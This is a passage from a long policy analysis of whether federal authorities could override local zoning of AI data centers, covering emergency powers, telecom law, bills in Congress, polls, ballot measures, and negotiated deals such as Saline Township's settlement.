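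FERC did not issue the national rule Wright had asked for. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s ratepayer protection pledge* describes FERC's 2026 action as a different approach that would likely be much faster. It says a bill from Heinrich would "reopen" the jurisdictional questions, so FERC had apparently avoided settling them. Congress has since directed regulators to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, which gives FERC a stronger basis for assigning those costs.

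None of this gives anyone the right to build. Even if FERC ordered a utility to connect a data center within 60 days, the developer would still need the county's permission to build it. Faster connections could also lead to more local fights, because developers would find more sites worth proposing.

### Emergency and defense powers

The emergency laws give little support to the claim that Trump already has the legal tools to override state data center moratoria. Overcash (2026) makes that claim in *How Trump can fight data center bans*, an opinion article in the *Washington Examiner*.

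Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run and utilities to make temporary connections during an electricity emergency. The administration has used this authority since May 2025 to keep old coal plants open. Such orders could help supply a data center with electricity, but section 202(c) has no provision for overriding zoning.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president give certain purchase orders priority over others and help finance production. He could use it to get a data center its transformers sooner. It is less clear whether he could use it to override a local government's order. In April 2020, Trump invoked the act to keep meatpacking plants open while local health officials were closing some of them. Tyson Foods later relied on federal direction when families of workers who had died of Covid sued it, but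 the Fifth Circuit found in 2022 that the government had only encouraged the company to stay open, not ordered it to. The ruling left open whether a binding federal order could have overridden the local closures.

A president who went further would face a 1952 precedent, in which the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A pending bill, H.R. 5927, would amend the Defense Production Act to speed up power plants, transmission lines and fuel supplies for "critical artificial intelligence infrastructure", so its sponsors evidently thought the existing act was insufficient even for energy supply.

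### Does section 253 already reach data centers?

Congress wrote section 253 to stop states and towns from blocking competition in telecommunications. *State Regulation of Data Centers*, by WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies in the field, suggests that some developers may try to use it against local limits on data centers. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr encouraged a related idea in 2025, when he said that states and localities might be regulating "a portion of AI services" too heavily and that section 253 might let the FCC respond. The agency then asked for comments on whether it could use the law against state AI regulation.

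The argument depends on two definitions in the 1996 law. Telecommunications means sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". A company provides a telecommunications service if it offers this to the public for a fee. An information service offers the ability to generate, store, transform, process or retrieve information via telecommunications. Section 253 protects only telecommunications services.

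A telephone call is telecommunications because the network delivers the caller's words unchanged. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the network that carries it to a data center may be providing telecommunications, but the model there generates and processes information, which fits the definition of an information service. Cloud storage fits that definition too. A data center that trains models is even harder to classify as telecommunications, since it may carry no messages for the public for months.

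The argument works better for "carrier hotels", buildings such as 60 Hudson Street in New York where telephone and internet companies connect their networks. A town that banned these buildings might well stop a carrier from providing service. But the carriers would have a stronger claim than the landlord, who may only be renting out space, and few disputed AI projects resemble carrier hotels.

A January 2025 ruling makes the theory even harder to defend. The Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules because it found that broadband providers offer an information service. If a company that connects homes to the internet isn't providing a telecommunications service, a company that runs an AI model over that connection is very unlikely to qualify. Carr had opposed the rules and welcomed the decision.

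A developer could answer that its building does both. In its 2018 small cell order, the FCC took the position that section 253 protects equipment carrying telecommunications even if it also carries other services. A developer might therefore set aside a room for a carrier's switches and claim protection for the whole site. But it would have to show that refusing the data center effectively prohibited the carrier's service, since otherwise any building could avoid zoning by leasing space to a carrier. That would be hard to show, because the carrier could usually put its switches in a much smaller building nearby.

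The FCC could adopt the broad reading anyway, but after *Loper Bright* and *McLaughlin*, judges would not have to follow it. They might uphold a rule limited to carrier hotels, but probably not one covering AI data centers in general.

WilmerHale also considers constitutional claims that don't require FCC action. A developer could argue that a local ban burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits residents, but this is difficult to prove, and the Supreme Court made it harder in a 2023 case about California's pork rules. A developer could also argue that a ban violates free speech by restricting access to chatbots, a claim the firm calls "creative". Developers have better arguments when a new rule applies to a project that is already built or permitted, as Prologis contends in Trenton, Ohio. Those arguments protect existing investments but don't give a company the right to build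 somewhere new.

### How wide is the carve-out in Trump's AI order?

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it objected to. It also asked White House advisers to draft a federal law preempting state AI laws, but the draft had to leave in place state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms".

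The Regulatory Review reports that the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers this exemption narrow. The order separately tells agencies to look for funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", and that provision has no exemption for data centers. The Center called such an exemption an "easy inclusion". The instructions to the Justice Department don't have one either.

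The Center is right about the text, but the practical risk depends on what counts as an AI law. A county's height limit applies to a building regardless of what the computers inside do. A state ban on buildings that train AI models is much easier to describe as an AI law. The words "generally applicable permitting reforms" could also let Congress set a 90-day deadline for every large industrial permit, which would benefit data centers without mentioning AI.

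In March 2026, the White House published recommendations asking Congress to preempt many state AI laws but leave states their zoning authority over where AI infrastructure goes. It also called for faster federal permits and for protecting households from higher electric bills. The administration had formally declined to seek the override that many local officials feared, but its position does not bind Congress, and the president could change his mind. In November, Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, warned against local moratoria while promoting the permitting package, Groetzinger reports.

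### The bills in Congress

The clearest proposal to protect local control is H.R. 10119, from Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican. As introduced in the U.S. House, the bill would bar federal agencies from overriding local siting decisions on non-federal land. It would also bar them from requiring a state or town to give up its authority as a condition of federal funding for data centers on that land.

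The bill has gaps. It restrains agencies, so a later Congress could still pass an override. A state could still overrule its towns. The funding clause covers only money for the data centers themselves, so an agency might still threaten a state's broadband grants. Even so, the bill would stop the FCC from adopting the section 253 theory and would block most attempts to use emergency powers against zoning.

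Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced H.R. 9262 in June to protect local zoning decisions on data centers. Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would restrict companies' ability to sue municipalities that reject their applications. Developers would also have to file a binding community benefit agreement, a contract promising money, limits or services to the host community, or lose federal tax incentives. This is nearly the reverse of the 1996 telecommunications law, which gave carriers a quick route to court and did not require them to give the town anything in return.

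Supporters of faster building have mostly avoided zoning. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas has proposed the DATA Act, which would exempt power systems with no connection to the grid from federal utility regulation. Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands* describes these as "grid-of-one" systems that would keep data centers from raising household bills. The bill would make it easier to build a data center with its own power plant, but the developer would still need the town's approval. Neighbors might also object more to a gas plant next door than to a power line.

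H.R. 8037, the Protect American AI Act, would have stopped courts from canceling federal permits even after finding the environmental review unlawful, according to Congress.wiki's *Protect American AI Act of 2026*. Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* describes how environmental groups stopped it. The bill would not have changed local zoning.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. This would also override local decisions, because a county that wanted a data center for its tax revenue could not have one. Heinrich opposes moratoria. He told E&E News (*Heinrich releases data center energy plan*) that developers would go to "the communities with the least ability to push back". That is a good argument against a patchwork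 of state and local bans, but a national moratorium would leave developers no American community to move to. The main risk of a national moratorium is that companies would build abroad instead.

*Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts*, a discussion draft from Senator Markey's office, takes a middle course. A federal commission would certify data centers, take public comments when it reassessed them, and fine those that no longer complied. Unlike FERC's certificates, which help pipeline companies build, these would hold data centers to federal standards.

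None of these bills would give a developer a federal right to build on private land over a town's refusal. Any that the current Congress doesn't pass before it ends on January 3, 2027, will expire.

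## How have residents and voters responded to data centers so far?

Most Americans say they would not want a data center near them, and by early November 2026 voters had sided with limits in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. Opposition has also delayed or stopped many projects, though the dollar totals in the news overstate how much it has stopped permanently. The federal government had not overridden local zoning of data centers while this opposition grew, so an override cannot have caused it. Evidence on what an override would add to the opposition is thin and comes mainly from West Virginia and Utah, where state law weakened residents' say.

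### How many projects has opposition stopped?

Most of the published figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, drew on research from May 2024 to March 2025. Data Center Watch searches local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements for opposition to large projects, and it warns that some of its figures are estimates.

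Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* and The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) give later totals for 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, Fortune (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) give totals for 2026.

| Period | Value of projects blocked or delayed | Opposition groups at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April–June 2025 | $98 billion | 188 |
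| All of 2025 | $156 billion | 396 |
| January–March 2026 | About $130 billion (75 projects) | 833 |
| April–June 2026 | $68 billion (45 projects) | 843 |

The total for the first half of 2026 therefore exceeded that for all of 2025, unless some projects were counted in both quarters. But the totals vary widely from quarter to quarter. One quarter accounted for almost two-thirds of the 2025 figure, which suggests that a few very expensive projects can make a temporary rise look like a lasting change. After Data Center Watch described early 2026 as a "structural shift", the total fell by nearly half.

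Adding delayed projects to blocked ones inflates the total. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, quotes the first report as finding that opponents had blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed another $46 billion. More than 70 percent of the combined total was for data centers that might still open. A $2 billion project delayed three months by an extra hearing adds as much to the total as a $2 billion project that the developer abandons. The public summaries for 2026 combine the two categories, so they don't show how much construction opponents have prevented.

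Projects also run late for reasons other than opposition. Data Center Watch itself says that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", because they also depend on utilities, infrastructure and the market. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that up to half of the world's projects due that year could be late, and listed power constraints and shortages of grid equipment alongside local resistance. When a project faces both local opposition and a wait for a grid connection, it is hard to tell which caused the delay.

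In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 66 percent of the protested projects that the group was tracking. This figure excludes projects that nobody protested, so it is not a rate for all data centers.

The number of opposition groups is better evidence that resistance has spread, although some of the increase may come from wider tracking. The first report covered 28 states, and by mid-2026 the researchers had found groups in every state except Hawaii. Petition signatures are weaker evidence. TechSpot reports that one petition against a Tennessee project, which anyone in the country could sign, collected more than 500,000 signatures, over a third of all those Data Center Watch counted on Change.org that quarter.

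### What do the polls measure?

The polls agree that most people dislike the idea of a data center nearby, but they ask about it in different ways.

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National, September 2025 | Would welcome a data center nearby | 44% |
| National, reported June 2026 | Oppose construction in their area | More than 70% |
| Pew, July–August 2026 | Uncomfortable with a new one opening in their area | 60% |
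| Ohio, October 2026 | Favor a temporary ban on new construction | 71% |

The first result appears in Fortune (2025), and the second in an opinion column, Denning (2026), *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a lower figure for local opposition. Oddly, fewer people told Pew they were uncomfortable than told another pollster they were opposed, although discomfort is milder than opposition. The wording or the sample evidently makes a difference of about ten points.

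That makes it difficult to measure change over time. If 44 percent would have welcomed a data center in September 2025, at most 56 percent could have been against one, and the later polls all found more opposition than that. Opinion has probably become more hostile, but it is unclear by how much without a series of polls that repeats the same question.

Pew's survey is the most informative because it covered 10,548 adults and asked about specific harms. *Map shows states welcoming data centers, and those pushing back* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that 54 percent said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, 50 percent for household energy costs, and 49 percent for nearby residents' quality of life. Democrats were more likely to be uncomfortable than Republicans (68 percent versus 54 percent), but majorities of both were. People who had heard more about data centers viewed them more negatively.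 This counts against the idea that opposition comes mainly from ignorance, though people may have heard more because they were already worried.

Local campaigners give much the same reasons. Jamil Davis, who organizes for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said utility bills and data centers came up "almost every time" he knocked on doors (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Others complain about water, farmland, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Some also fear that AI will take their jobs, a concern that changes to the building wouldn't address.

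None of these questions is about who should decide, so the polls give a good idea of how unpopular data centers are but very little evidence about the legitimacy of an override.

### How have towns voted?

In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed an early data center-related ballot measure by 2,710 votes to 1,371, or about 66 percent. The city must now get voters' approval before it creates a large tax incremental district, which uses the extra property tax from a new development to pay for costs such as its roads and pipes. The rule applies when the district's starting value is at least $10 million or the project costs exceed $10 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. It would also cover a subsidized factory, so residents were voting more for a say over public money than against data centers.

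Voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers citywide by 10,321 to 1,362 (about 88 percent in favor), and only another public vote can lift the ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

Other voters removed officials who had supported data centers. Missouri council members lost their seats that April, including in Festus, where the council had just approved a $6 billion project. MPR News' *Data center backlash ousts incumbents in some Minnesota towns* (2026) reports similar defeats in November. These races were about more than one issue, and before the midterms, Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found limited evidence that data centers consistently decide elections.

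The November 3 ballot measures are clearer evidence because voters were answering a specific question. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that favored them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Other trackers counted up to 46 measures, depending on what they included.

| What voters did | Measures |
| --- | --- |
| Banned all data centers | 5 |
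| Banned most or only the large ones | 12 |
| Adopted a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Added zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Refused rezoning, an approved use or negotiating terms | 6 |
| Expressed opposition in a non-binding vote | 9 |

Mahoney overstates the results in writing that voters in these places either banned data centers or halted all planned ones. Nine of the 40 votes had no legal force, and four of the rezoning votes were in one small city, Wilmington, Ohio. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Ohio held 21 of the 41 measures.

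The towns were also not a random sample. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which people organize where they are already angry. Mahoney's finding that 77 percent of voters rejected data centers is therefore a poor estimate of how an average town would vote. Still, opponents won in places as different as Ohio villages and California suburbs, and industry supporters did not find even a few towns where they could win a plain vote in favor.

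The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people where the company Applied Digital was already building a data center. Residents voted 325 to 105 against a charter amendment on large developments. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) explains that the amendment would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings based on "substantial" evidence before the city could approve a project. The 1996 telecommunications law has a similar requirement for when a town refuses a cell tower. The vote is weak evidence that residents support data centers, because the amendment would not have affected the existing project and the mayor argued that it would burden other businesses and cost a small city too much.

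Harwood's dispute was largely about secrecy. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* that the mayors of Harwood and nearby Fargo signed nondisclosure agreements with the developer in July 2025. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the amendment, said residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September. The company says it held town halls and other meetings beyond what the law required. Among people living near American wind farms, openness was the best predictor of a sense of fairness, so a late announcement could do lasting damage even if every later meeting went well.

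In many of these disputes, the town government sided with the developer. Harwood's council had rezoned 320 acres for industry. In Independence, Missouri, opponents petitioned for a vote on tax incentives, but a judge ruled that the city's ordinance was not subject to a referendum. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. These residents already felt overruled by their local officials. A federal law that overrode only local refusals would have changed nothing in such places, but one that also overrode local referendums would have taken away the residents' main remedy.

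### What have the states done?

States spent years competing for data centers with tax breaks, but many have now become more cautious. Bernard, who tracks bills for an environmental justice group, found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026) that about 32 percent of an earlier set of 308 bills offered or increased incentives, compared with 11 percent of 473 bills for the 2026 sessions.

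Maine nearly became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on data centers. The legislature passed one in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project at a former paper mill in Jay, which she said had strong local support. Towns could still impose their own restrictions, and in November Maine voters approved three local moratoria and a partial ban.

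In July, New York adopted a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind. Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that industry supporters feared it would embolden Democrats elsewhere. But the next large state to act was Texas, where Republican Governor Greg Abbott had ordered a pause on grid connections and an audit of projects by early August. A state pause matters more in Texas than elsewhere because counties there can do little to slow a project themselves.

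A statewide moratorium, like the proposed national one, also overrides towns that want a data center. New York is unusual because a state office can set aside local rules against wind and solar farms, while the state holds back data centers that some of the same towns might accept. Upstate residents could reasonably object to both policies because the state did not ask them.

Some local governments now act before anyone proposes a data center. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion project in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached nearby communities. Independence County, Arkansas, passed one lasting through 2031 because of its limited water supply. Each of these places had reason to worry that developers turned away elsewhere would come there next, so local refusals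 can spread even if public opinion of data centers doesn't change.

The November elections made further state limits likely. Newly elected governors in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas had promised to stop or pause construction, and the winners in New York and Oregon had promised to extend existing pauses. Stock and Thornton (2026), in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity*, report that the states where new governors made such promises have about 40 percent of the country's pending capacity. Some of these governors will need their legislatures to agree before they can keep their promises.

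### What happened in West Virginia and Utah?

West Virginia took the opposite course in April 2025, when it barred its counties and cities from limiting qualifying data centers. As passed, the law left the host county 30 percent of the property tax from a data center and sent most of the rest to state purposes, chiefly a fund for cutting the income tax. Because the same law took away residents' say and most of the usual compensation, any anger that followed could be about either.

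The best-known dispute is in Tucker County, a tourist area in the mountains, where Fundamental Data proposed a gas-fired power plant to supply a data center. Residents learned of the plan in March 2025 and had already begun to organize against it when the law passed shortly afterward. The override left them without a local permit to contest, so they turned to the state's air permit. The company had blacked out much of its application. State regulators approved the permit that August, and opponents appealed.

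The fight had moved to another forum, as the fight over the Pittsfield cell tower did. Air permitting is a poor substitute for zoning because regulators can consider emissions but not whether the project suits the town.

In Box Elder County, in northern Utah, local officials helped developers bypass residents. A project backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary would put data centers and gas power on about 40,000 acres and eventually use as much as 9 gigawatts. The developers worked through the Military Installation Development Authority, a state body that can take over land use decisions within its project areas. The county commissioners consented in May 2026, even though residents protested loudly at the meeting.

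Residents then sought a referendum to reverse the county's consent, and people across the state filed thousands of objections to a proposed change in water rights for the project, many of them worried about the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Because the county commissioners had agreed, the case doesn't show how people react when a state overrules their county. The project is also so large that it would probably have caused an uproar however it was approved.

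### Would an override add to this opposition or contain it?

Most of the opposition to data centers seen so far would probably continue after a federal override, because an override alone would not remove the main reasons people give for their opposition. A federal permit would not make a generator quieter or lower anyone's electric bill, though Congress could write noise limits or cost rules into the same law.

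There are two reasons to expect a federal override to add to residents' resentment. Many residents already complain that officials and developers decided without them, and an override would give people the same complaint in towns where the council had listened. It would also cancel votes that residents recently won, such as the Monterey Park ban that 10,321 people supported. People who had lived under the cell tower rules for years before anyone proposed an antenna on their street had no such victory to lose. Taking away a victory may well cause more resentment than never offering a vote, although none of the siting research has tested this.

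The argument that an override would contain opposition depends on how refusals spread. If Superior and Harpersville acted partly because they feared getting the projects their neighbors refused, a national rule could remove that fear, and fewer towns would feel they had to adopt a moratorium first. The cell tower rules offer some support for this view, since opposition to them never became a major national issue. But a tower is small, and people nearby use it to make calls. Data centers were already unpopular with majorities in both parties before any federal override, and several hundred organized groups opposed them.

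Ohioans banned or restricted data centers through local votes in November. A West Virginia town could not have enforced such a measure, so the lack of similar votes there is not evidence that residents consent. Researchers could compare the two states by surveying residents on both sides of the Ohio River about whether they accept the state's right to decide, separately from whether they want a data center, but nobody appears to have done so.

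For now, the best guess is that an override would get some projects past hostile councils and move much of the opposition to the state level. In much of the country, opponents would then be appealing to governors who have just won elections after promising a pause on data centers.

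## What have negotiated siting deals achieved?

Negotiated siting deals have brought local governments money, limits on noise and water use, and less conspicuous antennas, but they have done much less to end opposition. In 2018 three telecom companies promised San José, California, $24 million, largely because the city owned the light poles they wanted to use. In 2025 a data center developer promised Saline Township, Michigan, $14 million after suing it for refusing its project. Residents were still protesting the following summer.

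### What each side expects from a judge

In a 1979 article about divorce, the law professors Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser described couples as "bargaining in the shadow of the law". Most couples settled without a trial, but the terms they would accept depended on what each thought a judge would order. Towns and developers are in a similar position.

Suppose a data center is worth $100 million more to its developer at one site than anywhere else, but would do the town $20 million of harm. The town has refused it. A lawsuit would cost the developer $5 million and the town $1 million, and both sides think the developer has a 50 percent chance of winning. Suing is worth $45 million to the developer (half of $100 million, minus $5 million), so it would pay up to $55 million for a permit instead. The town expects to lose $11 million by going to court (half of $20 million, plus $1 million),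 so any payment above $9 million ($20 million minus $11 million) would leave it better off than fighting.

Now suppose a federal override raises the developer's chance of winning to 90 percent.

| | 50% chance of winning | 90% chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most the developer would pay | $55 million | $15 million |
| Least the town would accept | $9 million | $1 million |
| Halfway between | $32 million | $8 million |

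If the two sides split the difference, the payment to the town for the same building and noise falls from $32 million, which more than covers the harm, to $8 million, which covers less than half of it. Even a town that was certain to lose could get something, because the developer would still pay up to $5 million to avoid a lawsuit.

Real towns are harder to model because officials may overestimate the developer's chances of winning, or settle a case they would probably win to avoid risking a loss that would ruin the town's budget. Those officials may also live far from the site. A payment that covers the town's total harm can leave the nearest neighbors with most of the harm and little of the money.

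### The 1998 truce over moratoria

After the 1996 telecommunications law passed, some towns temporarily stopped accepting tower applications. Lopata (1999) explains that they wanted time to write ordinances that protected the community and complied with the new law. CTIA, the carriers' trade association, asked the FCC to preempt these moratoria. Ken Fellman, who chaired the FCC's advisory committee of state and local officials, replied that CTIA had tracked only 300 active moratoria among 36,000 local governments, according to RCR Wireless News' *Industry Gains Ground on Towers*. Neither side knew what the FCC would do, so both had a reason to talk.

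They announced an agreement in August 1998, after almost a year of meetings. Under its guidelines, a moratorium should have a fixed end date, and 180 days would often be long enough. The town should keep processing applications during the moratorium and not use it to stall. A company that thought a town was breaking the guidelines could ask for two volunteers, one from local government and one from the industry, who would try to settle the dispute within 60 days. The FCC's *Chairman William E. Kennard Announces Historic Agreement by Local and State Governments* (1998) confirmed that neither party had to accept the volunteers' recommendation and that both could still go to court. CTIA agreed to withdraw its petition but kept the right to file it again.

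Local governments got what they most wanted, since the FCC did not declare moratoria generally unlawful until 2018. It is unclear how much the agreement contributed to this outcome, or how many disputes the volunteers settled. When the Local and State Government Advisory Committee announced the agreement, it warned that the FCC might still have to rule on preemption in other cases. Residents had no role in the talks or the dispute process, so the agreement eased a conflict between officials and companies without testing whether the public accepted the towers.

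### Shared towers and fake trees

Many tower disputes ended in a compromise over design. If two carriers share a tower, the town gets one structure instead of two and the second carrier saves most of the cost of building. The FCC's *Nationwide Programmatic Agreement for the Collocation of Wireless Antennas*, signed with historic preservation officials, encourages sharing by exempting most antennas on existing structures from individual historic review. Disguises, such as the fake pine T-Mobile proposed in Roswell, cost the carrier more but directly address complaints about appearance.

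The 2012 Spectrum Act weakened some of these compromises. Once a tower is up, a town can't withdraw its permission and may later have to accept a taller one, so a cautious board now has a reason to resist even a well-designed first tower.

### San José's light poles

In 2017 the FCC set up a Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee to recommend ways to speed construction, including model codes for cities and states. Local officials were a small minority on the committee, whereas in the 1998 talks they had negotiated with the industry as an equal party. San José's mayor, Sam Liccardo, quit the committee in January 2018, and the city then made its own deals with the companies.

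San José's first agreement, in May 2018, let AT&T put 170 small cells on streetlights. Route Fifty's *San José Paves New Path to 5G With the Wireless Industry* (2018) reported that the deal would bring an estimated $5 million over up to 15 years to a new Digital Inclusion Fund. By mid-June the city had agreements with AT&T, Verizon and Mobilitie, a company that builds wireless networks. The agreements covered about 4,000 city-owned poles, and the city called the project the largest small cell deployment in any American city. According to Government Technology, the companies planned to invest more than $500 million, contribute $24 million to the fund and provide over $4 million in kind.

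The companies got quick access to thousands of poles, and the city got money to help poorer households get online. Shireen Santosham, the city's chief innovation officer, said that cities and companies could reach good deals "without circumventing local authority". Three months later, the FCC limited what cities could charge.

San José charged $750 per pole, and officials expected the fee to raise $2.2 million a year, according to the California Emerging Technology Fund's *San José Digital Inclusion Fund to Bring Internet to 5OK Homes*. At the $270 a year that the FCC's order presumed lawful, the same poles would have raised about $0.8 million. The FCC meant that amount to cover a city's costs, so little would have been left for home internet. The order did not immediately end San José's deals, and the City of San José (2019) still expected $24 million when it chose a nonprofit to manage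 the fund. But a city that began negotiating after the order could no longer require a company to offer a market price before giving it access to poles.

Other cities got less even without the limit. In Boston, Verizon promised a similar fund $1 million over eight years, about 0.3 percent of the nearly $300 million in investment it was adding. San José's $24 million was almost 5 percent of what the companies planned to invest there. The comparison is rough because Boston's contribution may have come on top of ordinary pole fees.

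San José's terms also would not have resolved every city's complaints. Government Technology's *San Jose ATT Small Cell Pact Important to Closing Citys Digital Divide* reports that Santa Rosa, north of San Francisco, paused small cells on city-owned poles in March 2018 after residents objected to their appearance and activists raised concerns about radiation. Paying for poor families' internet service would not have addressed either complaint.

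### Saline Township's settlement

Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan. In the summer of 2025, Related Digital asked the township to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a data center that OpenAI and Oracle would use. The planning commission rejected the request, and on September 10 the township board voted 4–1 to deny it. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* reports that the developer and the landowners sued two days later, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning, which means unlawfully excluding a legitimate land use.

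The township had no industrial land, which made the accusation hard to answer. Its insurance covered zoning cases only up to $500,000, including lawyers' fees, according to The Sun Times News' *An inside glimpse at a no win decision for Saline Township leaders*. The board's lawyers also warned that the developer could find a partner exempt from local zoning, such as a public university, and build without paying taxes. Residents heard about a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community, though the township's attorney, Fred Lucas, called such judgments rare.

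Within weeks, the board voted to settle. Lucas called the settlement "the lesser of two evils" and told reporters not to take the vote as support for the data center.

The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response* reports that the township board got the developer to raise its offer from $9 million to $14 million. The developer had offered $2 million for preserving farmland, $2 million for community projects and $5 million for fire departments. The board asked for $4 million for farmland and $8 million for the fire departments, and got both.

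The settlement became a consent judgment, an agreement that a court can enforce like any other ruling. Planet Detroit (2025) lists its main limits on the project:

- Noise may not exceed 55 decibels, which Lucas compared to ordinary conversation.
- The company may not use water for cooling, and it must protect local water supplies.
- It may not expand the data center, and it must preserve about 200 acres of the site as farmland, open space and wetlands.
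- It must set money aside for removing the facility.

The version the board approved also required the company to fix neighbors' wells if its water use dried them up. These protections are better than what the township would have gotten by refusing and then losing in court. But a neighbor who hears too much noise would probably have to persuade the township to enforce the judgment. Planet Detroit reports that in February 2026 a judge refused to let Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the site, join the case to challenge the judgment.

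Related Digital also committed in writing not to develop the 476 acres it owns in neighboring Bridgewater Township, but this promise is much weaker. Swanson (2025) points out that a new owner could build there because the land has no conservation easement. The company has said it has no plans to sell.

### How the price changed after the deal

The judgment also required Saline Township to approve a 12-year, 50 percent property tax break. The developer valued the project at $4.8 billion when the two sides settled. By July 2026 the estimate had risen to $43 billion. The tax break had grown with it, from less than $20 million a year to about $147 million, while the cash payments stayed at $14 million.

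A court judgment had made both the noise limit and the tax break enforceable. On July 14 the board tried to limit the tax break to the original value. Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026) reports that Related considered this inconsistent with the judgment. Three days later, the board reversed itself and approved the full tax break.

The township was bargaining mostly with tax revenue that would have gone to other public bodies. Of the $147 million a year that the project would still pay, $105 million would go to state and local education and $27 million to the county. If the forgone taxes would have been split the same way, schools and the county bear about 90 percent of the cost. They will still receive far more than the farmland would have paid them, so it would be wrong to count the whole tax break as a loss. But because the project's value could grow ninefold,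 a share of that value would have protected the township better than a payment fixed in dollars.

Haushalter and her attorney asked the state tax commission in August to reject the tax break. They argue that the township skipped a required public hearing, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break, an attorney argues* (2026). The township had scheduled one for the night of the rezoning vote, then dropped it as unnecessary once the board refused the project.

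Haushalter had earlier complained that the judgment was "negotiated and signed in secret". Lucas says the board only heard legal advice in closed session and voted in public. The minutes seem to contradict this account, but Planet Detroit (2025) attributes the discrepancy to a clerical error. Residents saw the board go into a private meeting for more than two hours and come out ready to accept a project it had just refused.

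Residents still opposed the project and spoke against it for nearly two hours before the July vote. Some accused board members of taking bribes, and others thought the township had settled for too little money. Tim Bruneau, a resident, said it should have asked for far more or refused to settle, because the sum was "probably a joke" to the developer.

An attempt to recall board members failed, but that is weak evidence of acceptance. Bridge Michigan's *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* (2026) counted at least 28 officials in eight Michigan communities who faced recall efforts over data centers. Only one would be on the November ballot, and several of the other efforts failed over signatures or petition wording. Developers also kept suing. In August, another company sued the city of Gibraltar over a one-year moratorium, according to CBS News' *Data center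 developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium*.

### Benefit agreements and the people who sign them

In Saline, the township signed for its residents, but residents' groups can also sign a community benefit agreement themselves. In 2001, a Los Angeles coalition signed one with the developer of an entertainment district beside the Staples Center. The published text includes $1 million for parks, local hiring, a goal that 70 percent of the jobs pay a living wage, and enough affordable units to make up a fifth of the new housing. In return, the groups promised not to oppose the project. They had leverage because the developer needed city approvals and subsidies quickly.

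A written promise is worth little if the people entitled to enforce it depend on the company for money. In 2005, eight groups signed an agreement for the Atlantic Yards development in Brooklyn, and the developer funded several of them. Other residents fought the project in court for years. The agreement called for an independent monitor to check that the developer kept its promises, but the developer never hired one.

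Officials can also disagree over whether a benefits package is good enough. Google wants to build a 1-gigawatt data center in Van Buren Township, near Detroit's airport. *Wayne County commissioners override veto to approve Google data center tax incentives* (Kast and Oldani, 2026) reports that Wayne County's executive, Warren Evans, vetoed a package of tax incentives and community benefits for the project, and that the county commissioners overrode him on October 1. *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026) reports that the township's planning commission approved the site plan two weeks later, clearing the last major permitting hurdle. Residents can't judge a package that combines benefits with a tax break until they know the difference between the two.

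### Promises to pay for power

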